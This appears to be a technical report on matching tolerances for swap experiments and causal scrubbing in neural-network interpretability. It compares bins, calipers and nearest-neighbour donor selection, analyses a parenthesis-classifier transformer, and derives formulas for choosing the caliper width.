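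In causal scrubbing, bins also prevent mismatches from accumulating over successive steps, which can happen with a caliper. Every donor in the chain comes from the original recipient's bin, so with 3 km bins the total drift stays below 3 km (own calculation).

Bins can also follow meaningful boundaries. In an example from Iacus and colleagues, a caliper of five years of education would match someone who dropped out of college with a first-year graduate student, while bins can separate school, college and postgraduate degrees. A network may have such boundaries too. If the taxi company charged a flat fare below 3 km and a distance rate above it, trips of 2.9 and 3.1 km might need very different activations.

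Bins require the experimenter to know where the boundaries are. If the network treats distance smoothly, a boundary at 3 km separates nearly identical trips on either side of it and groups a 3.1 km trip with one of 5.9 km. Bins then also match less closely than a caliper with the same number of donors. When feature values are evenly spread, the average squared difference between recipient and donor is w²/6 for a bin of width w, and c²/3 for a caliper that extends c on either side of the recipient. A bin with as many donors as the caliper has a width of 2c, so its average squared difference is 2c²/3, twice that of the caliper (own calculation). The difference is larger for the bin because a recipient near one edge can draw a donor from the far side.

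The original taxi example, with trips of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 km, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With two bins, one for trips up to 5 km and one for the rest, each recipient can draw from four lengths and the score is 72%. With the 3 km caliper, recipients can draw from 4.25 lengths on average, and the score is 76% (own calculations).

Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, makes a stronger case against bins. Units in the same bin don't match exactly. If treated units tend to be near the upper end of a bin and controls near the lower end, collecting more data won't remove the difference between their averages. The researcher then has to adjust for it with a regression model, which may be wrong.

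This objection mostly fails for swap experiments. Every input is used as a recipient, and the donors come from the same bin, so recipients and donors have the same average. Individual pairs still differ, however, and more data reduces those differences only by allowing narrower bins.

Wan's other objection, that fine bins run out of data as the number of covariates increases, does carry over to swap experiments. A common default in matching software divides each variable into 10 bins when there are 300 observations, so three variables produce 1,000 cells. If each of 300 inputs were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 74% would be alone and could match only themselves (own calculation). Wan recommends matching on propensity scores instead, which isn't an option in a swap experiment. The experimenter would have to use wider bins, or show that some of the features don't need matching.

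### Calipers favour inputs with many neighbours

A caliper suits a network that responds smoothly to a feature, because it centres each donor pool on its recipient. But the pools overlap, so the proof of Lemma 1 no longer holds.

Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, which are equally common, and the caliper is 1. A recipient at 0 can draw a donor at 0 or 1. A recipient at 1 can draw from all three values, and a recipient at 2 can draw a donor at 1 or 2. If each eligible donor has an equal chance, the shares are as follows (own calculation):

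| Recipient's value | Donor at 0 | Donor at 1 | Donor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All recipients together | 5/18 | 8/18 | 5/18 |

The value 1 makes up a third of the dataset but 44% of the donors, because it is within the caliper of every recipient, while 0 and 2 are each within the caliper of only two-thirds of them. In the proof for classes, the class size cancels because a donor and its recipient have the same pool. With a caliper, a recipient at 0 has two values in its pool and a donor at 1 has three, so the pool sizes don't cancel.

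Repeating the draws doesn't correct the imbalance. The eligible pairs form a network of neighbours, and choosing one donor after another amounts to a random walk on it. *Ensuring Reliable Monte Carlo Estimates of Network Properties* (2019) states that, in the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to its number of neighbours. If each value counts as its own neighbour, the middle value has three neighbours and the other two have two each, so the middle value's share of the draws settles at 3/7 (about 43%) and the others' at 2/7 each.

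With real data, inputs in crowded parts of the feature's range would supply too many activations, and rare or extreme inputs would supply too few. If a component mainly helps the network with extreme inputs, the experiment could then give the wrong impression of how much the component matters.

The same source describes a standard fix, the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, which adapts easily to donor selection. The adaptation here is an own derivation:

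1. Propose a donor at random from the recipient's pool.
2. Count the eligible donors that the recipient has, and the number that the proposed donor would have if it were the recipient.
3. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, recipient's count ÷ proposed donor's count).
4. If the proposal fails, keep the recipient's own activation.

In the three-value example, the experimenter draws a donor at 1 for a recipient at 0 half the time and accepts it with probability 2/3, so the swap happens a third of the time. For a recipient at 1, the experimenter draws a donor at 0 a third of the time and always accepts it. Swaps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 are now equally frequent, and all three values have a donor share of exactly one-third. The method works in general because it makes the probability of a swap between two inputs the same in both directions.

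The drawback is more self-matches. In this example, one proposal in nine fails, all at the values 0 and 2. If a failed proposal leaves the recipient matched with itself, it raises the score without testing anything. If the dataset contains other inputs with exactly the recipient's value, the experimenter can use one of those instead, which keeps the distribution correct and still makes a real swap. In the original taxi example, this version of the repair changes the score at 3 km from 76% to 78% (own calculation). A correction of that size may not justify the extra work, but an experimenter can't know how large the correction will be before comparing the donors with the recipients.

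The repair also restores only part of Lemma 1. Suppose two components carry the same value, so they always agree in the dataset. If the reference is 1 and each component gets its own donor, one may receive a 0 and the other a 2. This happens in about 7% of draws, with or without the repair (own calculation), and the rest of the network then receives a combination that never occurs in the data. Using one donor for both components would prevent this, but it would no longer test them separately. Bins can also create new combinations, but only of values that are already interchangeable under the hypothesis.

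A more basic problem is that a caliper is hard to interpret as a literal claim about the network. Suppose that swaps of up to 1 km really made no difference, and that the rest of the network used the component in the same way on every input. Then a 1 km trip could stand in for a 2 km trip, which could stand in for a 3 km trip, and so on up to 11 km. If the dataset had no gaps wider than 1 km between trip distances, distance wouldn't matter at all. With a caliper, then, the hypothesis can usually be only that small differences matter *little*, so some loss of performance is unavoidable even if the hypothesis is right.

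Gaps in the data remove both problems. The lengths of the original taxi trips come in pairs (1 and 2 km, 4 and 5 km, and so on), with at least 2 km between pairs. A caliper of 1 km therefore matches trips only within a pair, so it produces ordinary classes and Lemma 1 holds.

### Nearest neighbours fix the number of donors

A nearest-neighbour rule sets the number of donors, k, and lets the distance vary, so the tolerance is narrow where inputs are plentiful and wide where they are rare. This is convenient when the experimenter does not know what distance would be reasonable, or when the feature has several parts with different units. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026), for instance, draws each donor from the recipient's ten nearest neighbours, excluding the recipient itself, which would otherwise always be its own closest match.

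Stuart describes the choice of k, the number of matches, as a trade-off. The second, third and fourth matches are further away than the first, so using them increases bias, but averaging over more matches reduces variance. The same trade-off is milder in a swap experiment. With k = 1, the score depends on one donor for each recipient, but the experimenter can easily average over thousands of recipients.

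Stuart also warns that a nearest-neighbour rule can produce poor matches when no similar control exists. The usual remedy is to add a caliper and refuse any match outside it. If one control can serve several treated units, the result may depend on a few controls, so Stuart advises researchers to monitor how often they use each one.

Nearest-neighbour matching can reuse the same donor heavily in a swap experiment. If three inputs have the values 0, 3 and 4, and each takes its single nearest neighbour as donor, the inputs at 0 and 4 both use the one at 3, which uses the one at 4. The input at 3 then supplies two-thirds of the activations, and the input at 0 supplies none. The repair for calipers doesn't work directly here because one input can be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true. A modified version works if it accepts a proposed donor only when donor and recipient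 are on each other's nearest-neighbour lists, and otherwise keeps the recipient's own activation. In this example, the input at 0 would never be swapped (own derivation).

Another option is to match *without replacement*, using every input as a donor exactly once. This guarantees that donors and recipients have the same distribution, but each recipient has only one donor, so the experiment tests far fewer of the swaps that the hypothesis permits.

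All of these versions have trouble with features that have many parts. *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (Jin, 2026) studies one-to-one matching without replacement, which pairs treated and control units to minimise the total squared distance. The pairs remain inexact when the covariates are continuous. With at most three covariates, the remaining difference between the groups is negligible compared with sampling error under favourable conditions, including plenty of controls near every treated unit. Jin constructs examples with four covariates in which the difference is no longer negligible, and with more than four it can exceed the sampling error.

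Swap experiments have less room for error than Jin's result for up to three covariates suggests, because that result depends on mismatches cancelling across pairs, and in a swap experiment they mostly don't. The distance to the nearest neighbour also shrinks slowly as inputs are added. Making it ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as many inputs with one feature, but 10,000 times as many with four (own calculation).

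### The parenthesis classifier

The choice of form matters in practice only if it changes scores by a useful amount. The best evidence comes from a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that checks whether parentheses balance. Chan and colleagues tried several definitions of exact classes on it.

A balanced string, such as `(())`, has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and every opening one comes before its partner. The string `())(` has equal numbers but the wrong order. According to the explanation, the network checks the two conditions separately. The *equal count test* checks whether the numbers are equal. The *horizon test* works from the right and checks, at each position, whether the string from there onwards has no more opening than closing parentheses. The string `())(` fails the horizon test immediately because its last symbol is an opening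 parenthesis.

The network has three layers, each with two attention heads. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Under the explanation, head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. Later parts of the network turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass on the result of the count test, and head 2.1 combines the horizon results from all the positions.

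The researchers trained the network on 100,000 strings of up to 40 parentheses. Most were random, with extra balanced strings added, and some were deliberately tricky. The scrubbing experiments used only the random kind, of which about 26% were balanced. The network's accuracy on them was 99.99% and its loss was 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30. Each version of the hypothesis then went through 2,000 scrubbed runs, with these results:

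| Version | What donors had to agree on | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Equal count test for heads 1.0 and 2.0; horizon test for head 2.1 | 0.52 | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with `(` | 0.30 | 93% |
| 2a | As 1b, with separate donors for the information that heads 1.0 and 2.0 read | 0.55 | 88% |
| 3a | As 1b, with a separate donor for each position that head 2.1 reads | 0.97 | 77% |
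| 3b | As 3a, with an adjusted horizon test | 0.68 | 84% |
| Combined | A variant of 2a together with 3b | 1.22 | 72% |

These percentages look high partly because the baseline is so easy to beat. A rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which recovers 87% (own calculation). The combined version does worse than this rule. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

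#### Moving a boundary

In a run of version 1a, heads 1.0 and 2.0 each received activations from a random string that matched the recipient's result on the equal count test. Head 2.1 received activations from a string that matched the recipient's result on the horizon test, and all other inputs to the answer came from an unrelated string.

The problem was strings like `)(()`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but start with a closing one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat such strings as unbalanced. Version 1a put them in the same class as balanced strings, so a balanced recipient could receive an activation that signalled "unbalanced". The loss on balanced strings was 1.31, compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

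Version 1b moved these strings into the other class. This ruled out some swaps and allowed others, such as giving unbalanced recipients activations from `)(()`. The loss on unbalanced recipients fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.18, and the loss on balanced recipients halved to 0.65. If the heads had treated `)(()` as balanced, the new swaps would have increased the loss on unbalanced recipients.

The score rose by 5 points because the boundary moved to a better place, although the new rule wasn't simply stricter than the old one. The error would have been hard to notice from the 88% alone. Every string that has equal numbers of `(` and `)` and starts with `)` also fails the horizon test, so the algorithm that version 1a describes always gives the right answer. Version 1a is wrong only about which head carries which information.

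Even version 1b has imperfect classes. When the researchers measured head 2.0's influence on the answer, they found that the head classified about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test as unbalanced, even though these strings pass both checks that version 1b assigns to it.

#### Adding more draws

Version 2a made a more specific claim about where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. The relevant output of head 0.0 now came from a further donor, which had to match on the combined check of equal numbers and an opening `(`. The separate information about the string's first symbol came from another donor, which had to match only on that symbol. The score fell from 93% to 88% because each new draw from an imperfect class could lower it further.

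The researchers also tried a completely random donor for head 0.0 and the score was 84%, so matching at that head raises the score by only 4 points. This is modest evidence that the head carries the information, and a reader who saw only the 88% would probably think the evidence was stronger.

In a variant of 2a, the researchers used a formula to predict head 0.0's output from the proportion of opening parentheses, and freely swapped the part of the output that the formula didn't predict. The score stayed at 88%. This supports the formula but adds little evidence that the head computes the right proportions, since errors in those would already have lowered the score in 2a.

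#### Many positions, many chances to fail

Version 3a had the largest fall. Head 2.1 detects a failure at any position, and this version gave every position its own donor, which had to agree with the reference string on the horizon test at that position. A string of 40 parentheses therefore needed about 40 independent draws, and a false sign of failure in just one of them could make the network classify a balanced string as unbalanced.

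Small errors add up quickly under these conditions. If 1% of donors at each position carry a false sign of failure, about 33% of balanced strings of length 40 will contain at least one. At 5%, about 87% will (own calculations). The experiment showed this pattern, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings that accounts for nearly all of the average loss of 0.97.

The false signs came largely from head 0.0, which attends mostly to the positions the horizon test covers but also somewhat to earlier ones. A position could therefore pass the test while its activation still carried evidence of a failure earlier in the string. Version 3b replaced the plain proportion with one that included the earlier positions, weighted by the attention they receive, and kept the cut-off at one-half. Many of the misleading activations moved into the "fail" class, and the score rose from 77% to 84%. The improvement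 was on balanced strings, as expected from this explanation.

Drawing more donors doesn't always lower the score. The activation at each position is a sum of several terms, and in two further versions the researchers took different terms from different donors. The score rose from 77% to 84% in one version and to 81% in the other, apparently because mixing the terms diluted the false signs of failure. The researchers didn't accept these gains, because a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different donors also allows them all to come from the same one, which gives a lower score. They suggested letting an adversary choose between the two options. An experimenter therefore has to specify which parts of an activation share a donor as well as how close that donor must be.

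The researchers found some of the boundaries by replacing one position at a time and studying the donors that gave the highest loss. They discovered that the end of the string carries information about its last parenthesis, so they required donors at that position to match on the last parenthesis. The same method could help to choose bins for other features, as long as the final score is computed on inputs that weren't used to choose the bins.

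#### A caliper on the count

A caliper would have worked badly for this network. Suppose the experimenter had decided that two strings are equivalent if their numbers of opening parentheses differ by at most one. That is the smallest possible caliper apart from zero, and in a string of 40 it sounds strict. A random string with equal numbers has 20 opening parentheses, so its donors would have 19, 20 or 21. There are C(40, 20) strings with 20, and 20/21 times as many with each of the other two counts. The proportion of donors that also have equal numbers is

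1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 20/21) ≈ 34%

About two-thirds of the donors would fail the equal count test (own calculation), even though all were near matches. The proportion would be higher in the actual dataset, which has extra balanced strings, but the problem would be the same. The caliper would also rule out swaps between strings with 5 and 15 opening parentheses, even though both fail the test.

The right form of equivalence depends on how the rest of the network uses a component's activation, as well as on the kind of quantity the component represents. The proportion that head 0.0 computes is continuous, which might suggest a caliper, but under the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 use it only to check whether it is exactly one-half, together with a check on the first symbol.

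## Setting the width of the tolerance

The standard caliper width in matching studies is 0.2 standard deviations, which a July 2026 guide, *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio*, still describes as commonly recommended. In a swap experiment, this width would work well for some networks, but for others it would lower the score by 8 points or more even if the hypothesis were exactly right. The difference comes from the rule's original purpose.

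### The origin of the 0.2 rule

In 1973, Cochran and Rubin analysed studies with one continuous confounder, a background characteristic related to both treatment and outcome. The confounder's average differs between the treated and control groups, which biases the comparison, and matching within a caliper removes part of that bias. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means* (Austin, 2010) reports their results for a confounder with the same variance in both groups. Calipers of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations removed 99%, 95%, 89%, 82% and 74% of the bias, respectively.

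A tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations works so well largely because mismatches in opposite directions cancel, as a short calculation shows (own derivation). Suppose a treated person's match is a random control within a distance c. The mismatches would average out to zero if controls were equally common on both sides of the treated person, but they are slightly more common on the side nearer the control group's average, so a small difference between the groups remains. For a normally distributed confounder with standard deviation s, this difference is about (c/s)²/3 of the original one. That is 1.3% at 0.2 standard deviations and 5.3% at 0.4, which agrees with Cochran and Rubin's figures.

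Rosenbaum and Rubin (1985), in *Constructing a Control Group Using Multivariate Matched Sampling Methods*, applied these results to propensity scores while planning a study of Danish children exposed to barbiturates before birth. They had 221 exposed children and 7,027 potential controls. The log-odds of exposure varied 2.3 times as much among the exposed children, measured by variance, which made matching harder because many of them had values that were rare among the controls. At a variance ratio of 2, calipers of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations remove 98%, 93% and 86% of the bias. Rosenbaum and Rubin hoped to remove at least 90%, so they used a caliper of 0.25 standard deviations. Four exposed children had no control within that distance and were matched to the nearest one instead.

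Rosenbaum and Rubin chose 0.25 for one dataset, based on a target for the remaining bias and the measured spread in each group, though Stuart describes it as their general suggestion. An experimenter can apply the same reasoning to a swap experiment and may get a different number.

### Austin's simulations

Austin noted that medical researchers had used many different calipers, mostly without a theoretical reason, and ran simulations to find the best one. For each type of outcome and size of treatment effect, he generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 subjects, with ten covariates and about a quarter of the subjects treated. He then matched treated and untreated subjects in each dataset on the log-odds of treatment, using 50 calipers from 0.05 to 2.50 standard deviations.

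The simulations measured a trade-off between bias and variance. A narrow caliper produces closer matches, which reduces bias, but leaves some treated subjects unmatched, so the estimate rests on fewer pairs and varies more from one dataset to the next. The mean squared error combines both problems. When the outcome was continuous, these calipers had the lowest mean squared error:

| Covariates | Best caliper (standard deviations) |
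|---|---|
| Ten independent normal | 0.20 |
| Ten correlated normal | 0.10 |
| Five binary, five normal | 0.35 |
| Nine binary, one normal | 0.55 |
| Ten binary | 0.80 |

Austin recommended 0.2 because it was at or near the best value when at least some covariates were continuous. That width removed at least 98% of the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When all the covariates were binary, the width hardly mattered.

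The caliper's width also hardly mattered in Austin's real example, a study of 7,613 heart failure patients, some of whom left hospital with a prescription for beta-blockers. The narrowest caliper produced 2,054 pairs and the widest 2,078, and the estimated reduction in deaths within a year stayed between 4.7 and 4.8 percentage points.

These results may not carry over to a swap experiment, because "caliper matching" has two meanings. According to *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Kormos, van der Pas and van der Vaart, 2023), some researchers take the nearest control and use the caliper only to reject poor matches, while others use every control within the caliper and weight them equally. Widening the caliper does little harm under the first method to a subject who already has a close match, but under the second it brings in worse matches for everyone.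 An experimenter who draws donors at random from within the tolerance is using the second method, so the full width of the caliper affects the score.

### Calipers in large samples

With the second method, a caliper that is a fixed fraction of a standard deviation leaves some bias however large the sample is. Kormos and colleagues prove that the bias disappears if the caliper shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of units. That caliper is just wide enough for every unit to have a match in large samples, and the number of matches per unit grows roughly as log(n). Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 would make the caliper about 7.5 times narrower (own calculation). The result applies to matching on a propensity score and requires treated and control units throughout the same range of scores.

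Close matches are harder to find on several continuous covariates than on one. Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, studied nearest-neighbour matching on k continuous covariates in a sample of N units. The distance to the nearest match shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), and the bias may shrink no faster. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). In large samples, the bias is therefore negligible beside the sampling error with one covariate, but it can be of the same order with two and can dominate with three or more.

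Covariates with a limited number of values don't add to k, because large samples contain exact matches on them. *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026) likewise states that the bias is zero when discrete covariates match exactly.

Matching can also be easier than the number of covariates implies. Viel (2026) proves in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* that the error depends on the covariates' *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which they vary independently. If a hypothesis feature consists of a trip's distance, duration and fuel consumption, and these are nearly proportional, finding a close donor is not much harder than for distance alone.

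All of these results compare bias with sampling error, because the validity of a confidence interval depends on their relative size. In a swap experiment, the tolerance error has to be small compared with the hypothesis error the researcher wants to detect.

The two settings also need different measures of closeness. King and Nielsen claim that narrowing the caliper on a propensity score can eventually make balance worse, where they measure imbalance by the average distance between the covariates of matched units. Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, objects that distances are never negative, so this measure can't show when mismatches cancel across pairs. A measure of that kind is close to the right one for a swap experiment, where mismatches mostly don't cancel.

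### The tolerance curve for a linear readout

The *tolerance curve* is the faithfulness score plotted against the tolerance. Its shape depends on the *readout*, which is how the rest of the network turns the component's activation into an output. The formulas in the rest of this section are this report's own derivations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the hypothesis is right, that the network is accurate, and that each recipient has many donors spread evenly on both sides of it.

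Take a network whose output is a × h, where h is the hypothesis feature, and measure its loss by squared error. If the feature has standard deviation s and the caliper is c, the score follows in three steps:

1. The difference between donor and recipient is equally likely to be anywhere from −c to c, so its average square is c²/3. The swaps therefore add a²c²/3 to the loss.
2. Two random inputs differ by 2s² in average square, so shuffling the labels adds 2a²s².
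3. The proportion of the loss that the swaps fail to recover is the first quantity divided by the second, and a cancels.

The result is

**loss recovered ≈ 1 − (c/s)²/6**

A caliper of 0.2 s lowers the score by only 0.7 points, a caliper of 0.5 s by about 4, and a caliper of s by about 17. Random noise in the labels doesn't change the formula, because it adds the same amount to the original, scrubbed and shuffled losses.

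Other smooth readouts can cost more. If the output is g(h) for some smooth function g, the same steps give

**loss recovered ≈ 1 − c² × (average of g′(h)²) ÷ (6 × variance of g(h))**

where g′ is the slope of g. For a normally distributed feature, a standard result called the Poincaré inequality implies that the cost is lowest when g is a straight line. So 0.7 points is the best case for a smooth readout at 0.2 s. If the output is instead a sine wave that repeats every s, the same caliper covers a good part of each cycle and costs about 24 points.

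### The tolerance curve for a threshold

Many hypothesis features matter only because the network compares them with a cut-off. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and the network outputs "yes" whenever the feature is above its mean. The score uses the error rate instead of the loss.

Only recipients within c of the threshold can receive a donor from the other side. A recipient exactly at the threshold does so half the time, and a recipient at a distance of c never does, so the average for this group is about a quarter. The group makes up about 0.8 × c/s of all inputs, which gives an error rate of about 0.2 × c/s. Shuffling the labels gives an error rate of one-half. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

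**loss recovered ≈ 1 − 0.4 × c/s**

A caliper of 0.2 s now causes a drop of about 8 points, 12 times as large as with a linear readout. The formula also holds for the logarithmic loss if the network gives all its answers the same confidence, because every error then adds the same amount.

Narrowing the caliper also helps less. Halving it divides the cost by four with a linear readout but only by two with a threshold.

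| Readout | Cost at 0.1 s | Cost at 0.2 s | Cost at 0.5 s | Caliper that costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 4 points | 0.24 s |
| Sine wave with period s, squared error | 6 points | 24 points | 100 points | 0.04 s |
| Threshold at the mean, error rate | 4 points | 8 points | 20 points | 0.025 s |

The drop in score also depends on the position of the threshold. If f is the density of the feature at the threshold and p is the proportion of inputs above it, the drop is about c × f ÷ [4p(1 − p)]. For a threshold two standard deviations above the mean, a caliper of 0.2 s lowers the score by about 12 points. Fewer inputs are near the threshold, but shuffling also causes fewer errors because nearly all the labels are the same, and this second effect is larger.

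A real network may switch from "no" to "yes" gradually. The error then grows with the square of c when the caliper is much narrower than the range over which the output changes, and roughly in proportion to c when it is much wider.

The same threshold would be much less of a problem for a matching study, because mismatches that cross it in opposite directions would mostly cancel in the average outcome.

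The bias–variance trade-off also differs. In Austin's simulations, a caliper narrower than 0.2 lost pairs and made the estimate noisier. In a resampling ablation, an experimenter can keep narrowing the tolerance without this loss of precision until some recipients run short of donors. With 2,000 scrubbed runs, the number Chan and colleagues used for each version of their hypothesis, the standard error of the threshold score at 0.2 s is about 0.9 points. More runs would reduce the standard error but leave the 8-point tolerance error unchanged.

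### Several matches in a row

The cost rises when a full causal scrub matches on the same feature several times. If the mismatches at successive steps are independent, their average squares add up. After L matches with a linear readout,

**loss recovered ≈ 1 − L × (c/s)²/6**

With three matches at a tolerance of 0.2 s, the loss is 2 points. The typical drift is much smaller than the maximum. For three matches at a tolerance of 3 km, the root-mean-square drift is about 3 km and the maximum is 9 km.

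For a threshold readout, the loss depends on the average absolute drift, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of matches, L. Three matches at 0.2 s lose about 13 points, compared with 8 for one match. With either readout, the experimenter can keep the loss the same as for one match by dividing the caliper by about √L, a correction that bins don't need.

### Telling a wrong feature from a wide tolerance

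Suppose a network reads a trip's distance linearly but the researcher thinks that it reads duration. Let r be the correlation between the two, and suppose that distance equals a multiple of duration plus an unrelated remainder. Matching on duration controls the first part, which accounts for a proportion r² of the variance in distance, and leaves the remainder random. The score is then

**loss recovered ≈ r² × [1 − (c/s)²/6]**

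where s is the standard deviation of duration, the feature used for matching. With a correlation of 0.95, even exact matching recovers only 90%. The right feature has about the same score with a caliper of 0.76 s, so a single score of 90% can't distinguish a subtly wrong hypothesis from a correct one tested with loose matches.

The two curves separate only as the caliper approaches zero:

| Caliper | Right feature | Wrong feature, r = 0.95 |
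|---|---|---|
| 0.76 s | 90.4% | 81.6% |
| 0.38 s | 97.6% | 88.1% |
| Limit at zero | 100% | 90.3% |

If exact donors are unavailable, the experimenter can estimate the limit from two wider calipers. With a linear readout, the score falls in a straight line when plotted against c², so the limit is

**[4 × (score at c) − (score at 2c)] ÷ 3**

For the right feature, this gives (4 × 97.6 − 90.4) ÷ 3 = 100%. For the wrong feature, it gives (4 × 88.1 − 81.6) ÷ 3, which is about 90%, and the shortfall from 100% at the limit is the hypothesis error.

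A threshold makes a wrong feature look much worse. If the two features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, exact matching on the wrong one recovers only about 72%, because the unmatched part of the right feature often puts donor and recipient on opposite sides of the threshold. Matching on the right feature gives the same score at a caliper of about 0.7 s.

The slopes near zero also differ. Widening the caliper from zero to 0.2 s lowers the score by 8 points for the right feature but only about 1 for the wrong one, since the remainder has already blurred the threshold. Leveling off well below 100% as the caliper narrows is therefore a sign of hypothesis error, but the limit can't be read from a curve that is still rising steeply at the narrowest caliper.

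These estimates depend on having real donors, not self-matches, at the calipers used.

### When the approximations fail

The formulas assume a caliper that is small compared with the spread of the feature. For a normal feature with a linear readout, the approximation is still good at c = s, where it gives 83.3% and numerical integration gives 83.8%. At c = 2s it gives 33%, but the true value is about 46%. The error arises because the formulas assume evenly spread donors, while at this width most recipients have more donors towards the middle of the distribution.

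Coarse or uneven data can make the formula inaccurate at smaller calipers. In the taxi example without the night charge, trip distances have a standard deviation of 3.4 km. The formula predicts a score of 87% at 3 km, but the actual score is 83%. Because distances are whole kilometres, many donors are exactly 3 km away, at the edge of the caliper, so the average squared mismatch is 4 rather than the 3 assumed in the formula.

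For a threshold, the error from inexact matching depends on how many inputs are close to it. If the threshold lies in a gap between two clusters of feature values, any caliper narrower than the gap adds no error. The error is larger than the formula for a normally distributed feature gives when inputs are concentrated around the threshold.

The standard deviation can be a poor guide to caliper width when a few inputs have extreme values. Suppose 99% of a feature's values have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1%, with the same mean, have a standard deviation of 50. The overall standard deviation is 5.1, so a caliper of "0.2 standard deviations" is slightly wider than one standard deviation of the ordinary inputs. With a threshold at the mean, the loss would be about 40 points. An experimenter with data like this should measure the caliper against the spread of the ordinary inputs.

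The readout may also depend on the rest of the input. For example, a network might use distance only for trips outside the city. An average over all recipients would then make the tolerance look harmless even though it was too wide for those trips.

### Choosing a width from the readout

The experimenter first needs to decide how much tolerance error is acceptable. If two hypotheses are likely to differ by 5 points, a tolerance error of 1 point is probably small enough, but one of 8 points could hide the difference.

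The readout is often unknown, but the experimenter can measure its effect by setting some inputs aside, swapping activations between pairs at many different distances, and plotting the average rise in loss against distance. With a linear readout and squared error, the rise is proportional to the square of the distance. With a threshold readout and error rate as the loss, it is roughly proportional to the distance itself. The loss added by a caliper c is approximately the average height of the plot between 0 and c, minus its height at 0, so the experimenter can choose a suitable width from the plot without knowing the exact form of the readout. If the plot starts above zero, its starting height is an estimate of the hypothesis error.

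When the readout clearly fits one of the simple cases, the formulas can be solved for the caliper. For an acceptable error of e, written as a proportion, the caliper is s × √(6e) for a linear readout and 2.5 × e × s for a threshold at the mean of a normal feature. If the acceptable error is 5 points, the caliper can be up to 0.55 s in the first case and 0.125 s in the second. At that level, the 0.2 rule is stricter than necessary for the linear readout and too loose for the threshold.

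A feature with several parts may need several widths. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (Che, Meng and Miratrix, 2024) lets the researcher set a separate caliper for each covariate, so that the most important ones match most closely. Suppose a network adds two independent quantities that account for 90% and 10% of the variance in the output. With a linear readout, the total loss is the average of the two separate losses, weighted by these shares. Calipers of 0.2 standard deviations on the first quantity and 0.6 on the second give a loss of 1.2 points. Swapping the calipers raises the loss to 5.5 points, although it leaves the same number of donors on average if both quantities are normally distributed.

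Che and colleagues acknowledge that requiring close matches on all covariates together can be unnecessarily strict in a matching study. If each covariate contributes separately to the outcome, the groups only need to have similar distributions of each covariate. This is not enough in a swap experiment, because individual mismatches matter.

If the measurements show a sharp threshold, a narrower caliper may be the wrong remedy. Placing a bin boundary at the threshold prevents donors from crossing it, so the tolerance adds no bias however wide the bins are. The experimenter is then testing a different hypothesis, that all that matters about the component's value is which side of the threshold it is on.

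## Checking that every input has donors

The tolerance that suits the readout may be so narrow that some inputs in the dataset have no eligible donors. An experimenter can check this before running any swaps, because the hypothesis feature alone determines which donors are eligible.

When recipients and donors come from the same dataset, the experimenter has to count each recipient's eligible donors, leaving out the recipient itself. Matching studies usually check for common support by comparing the ranges of the treated and control groups' propensity scores. The equivalent check is no use here because recipients and donors have identical ranges. For example, a dataset's only 9.6 km trip is always within the range of donor distances, since it is one of the donors.

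### Donor counts

The count should also leave out exact copies of the recipient, which are common in large text datasets. A copy produces the same activations as the recipient, so swapping them in changes nothing.

The average number of donors per input can be high even when some inputs have none, so it helps to plot each input's donor count against its feature value. For example, with 2,000 inputs, a normally distributed feature and a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations, a recipient at the mean has about 317 donors. A recipient two standard deviations from the mean has about 44, one at three has about 4, and one at 3.5 has on average less than one (own calculations).

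If the feature has several parts, donors have to match on all of them at once. Che and colleagues give an example in which two treated units have the same average on each covariate as two control units, but neither treated unit has a control near it. Checking each covariate separately would miss the problem.

Suppose that 2,000 inputs have several independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a donor must be within 0.05 of the recipient on every feature. About a tenth of the inputs qualify on any one feature, so each additional feature divides the number of donors by ten (own calculations):

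| Features | Expected donors per recipient | Recipients with no donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 82% |

These figures exclude the edges of the range, where recipients have donors mostly on one side. Including the edges raises the last two percentages to about 16% and 84%.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports some of these numbers for a real swap experiment. The researchers gave the language model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, asked how confident it was in each answer, and moved activations between questions. They sorted question and answer lengths into bins, and donors had to resemble recipients in both lengths. The question bins matched in every case and the answer bins in 94% to 100% of cases.

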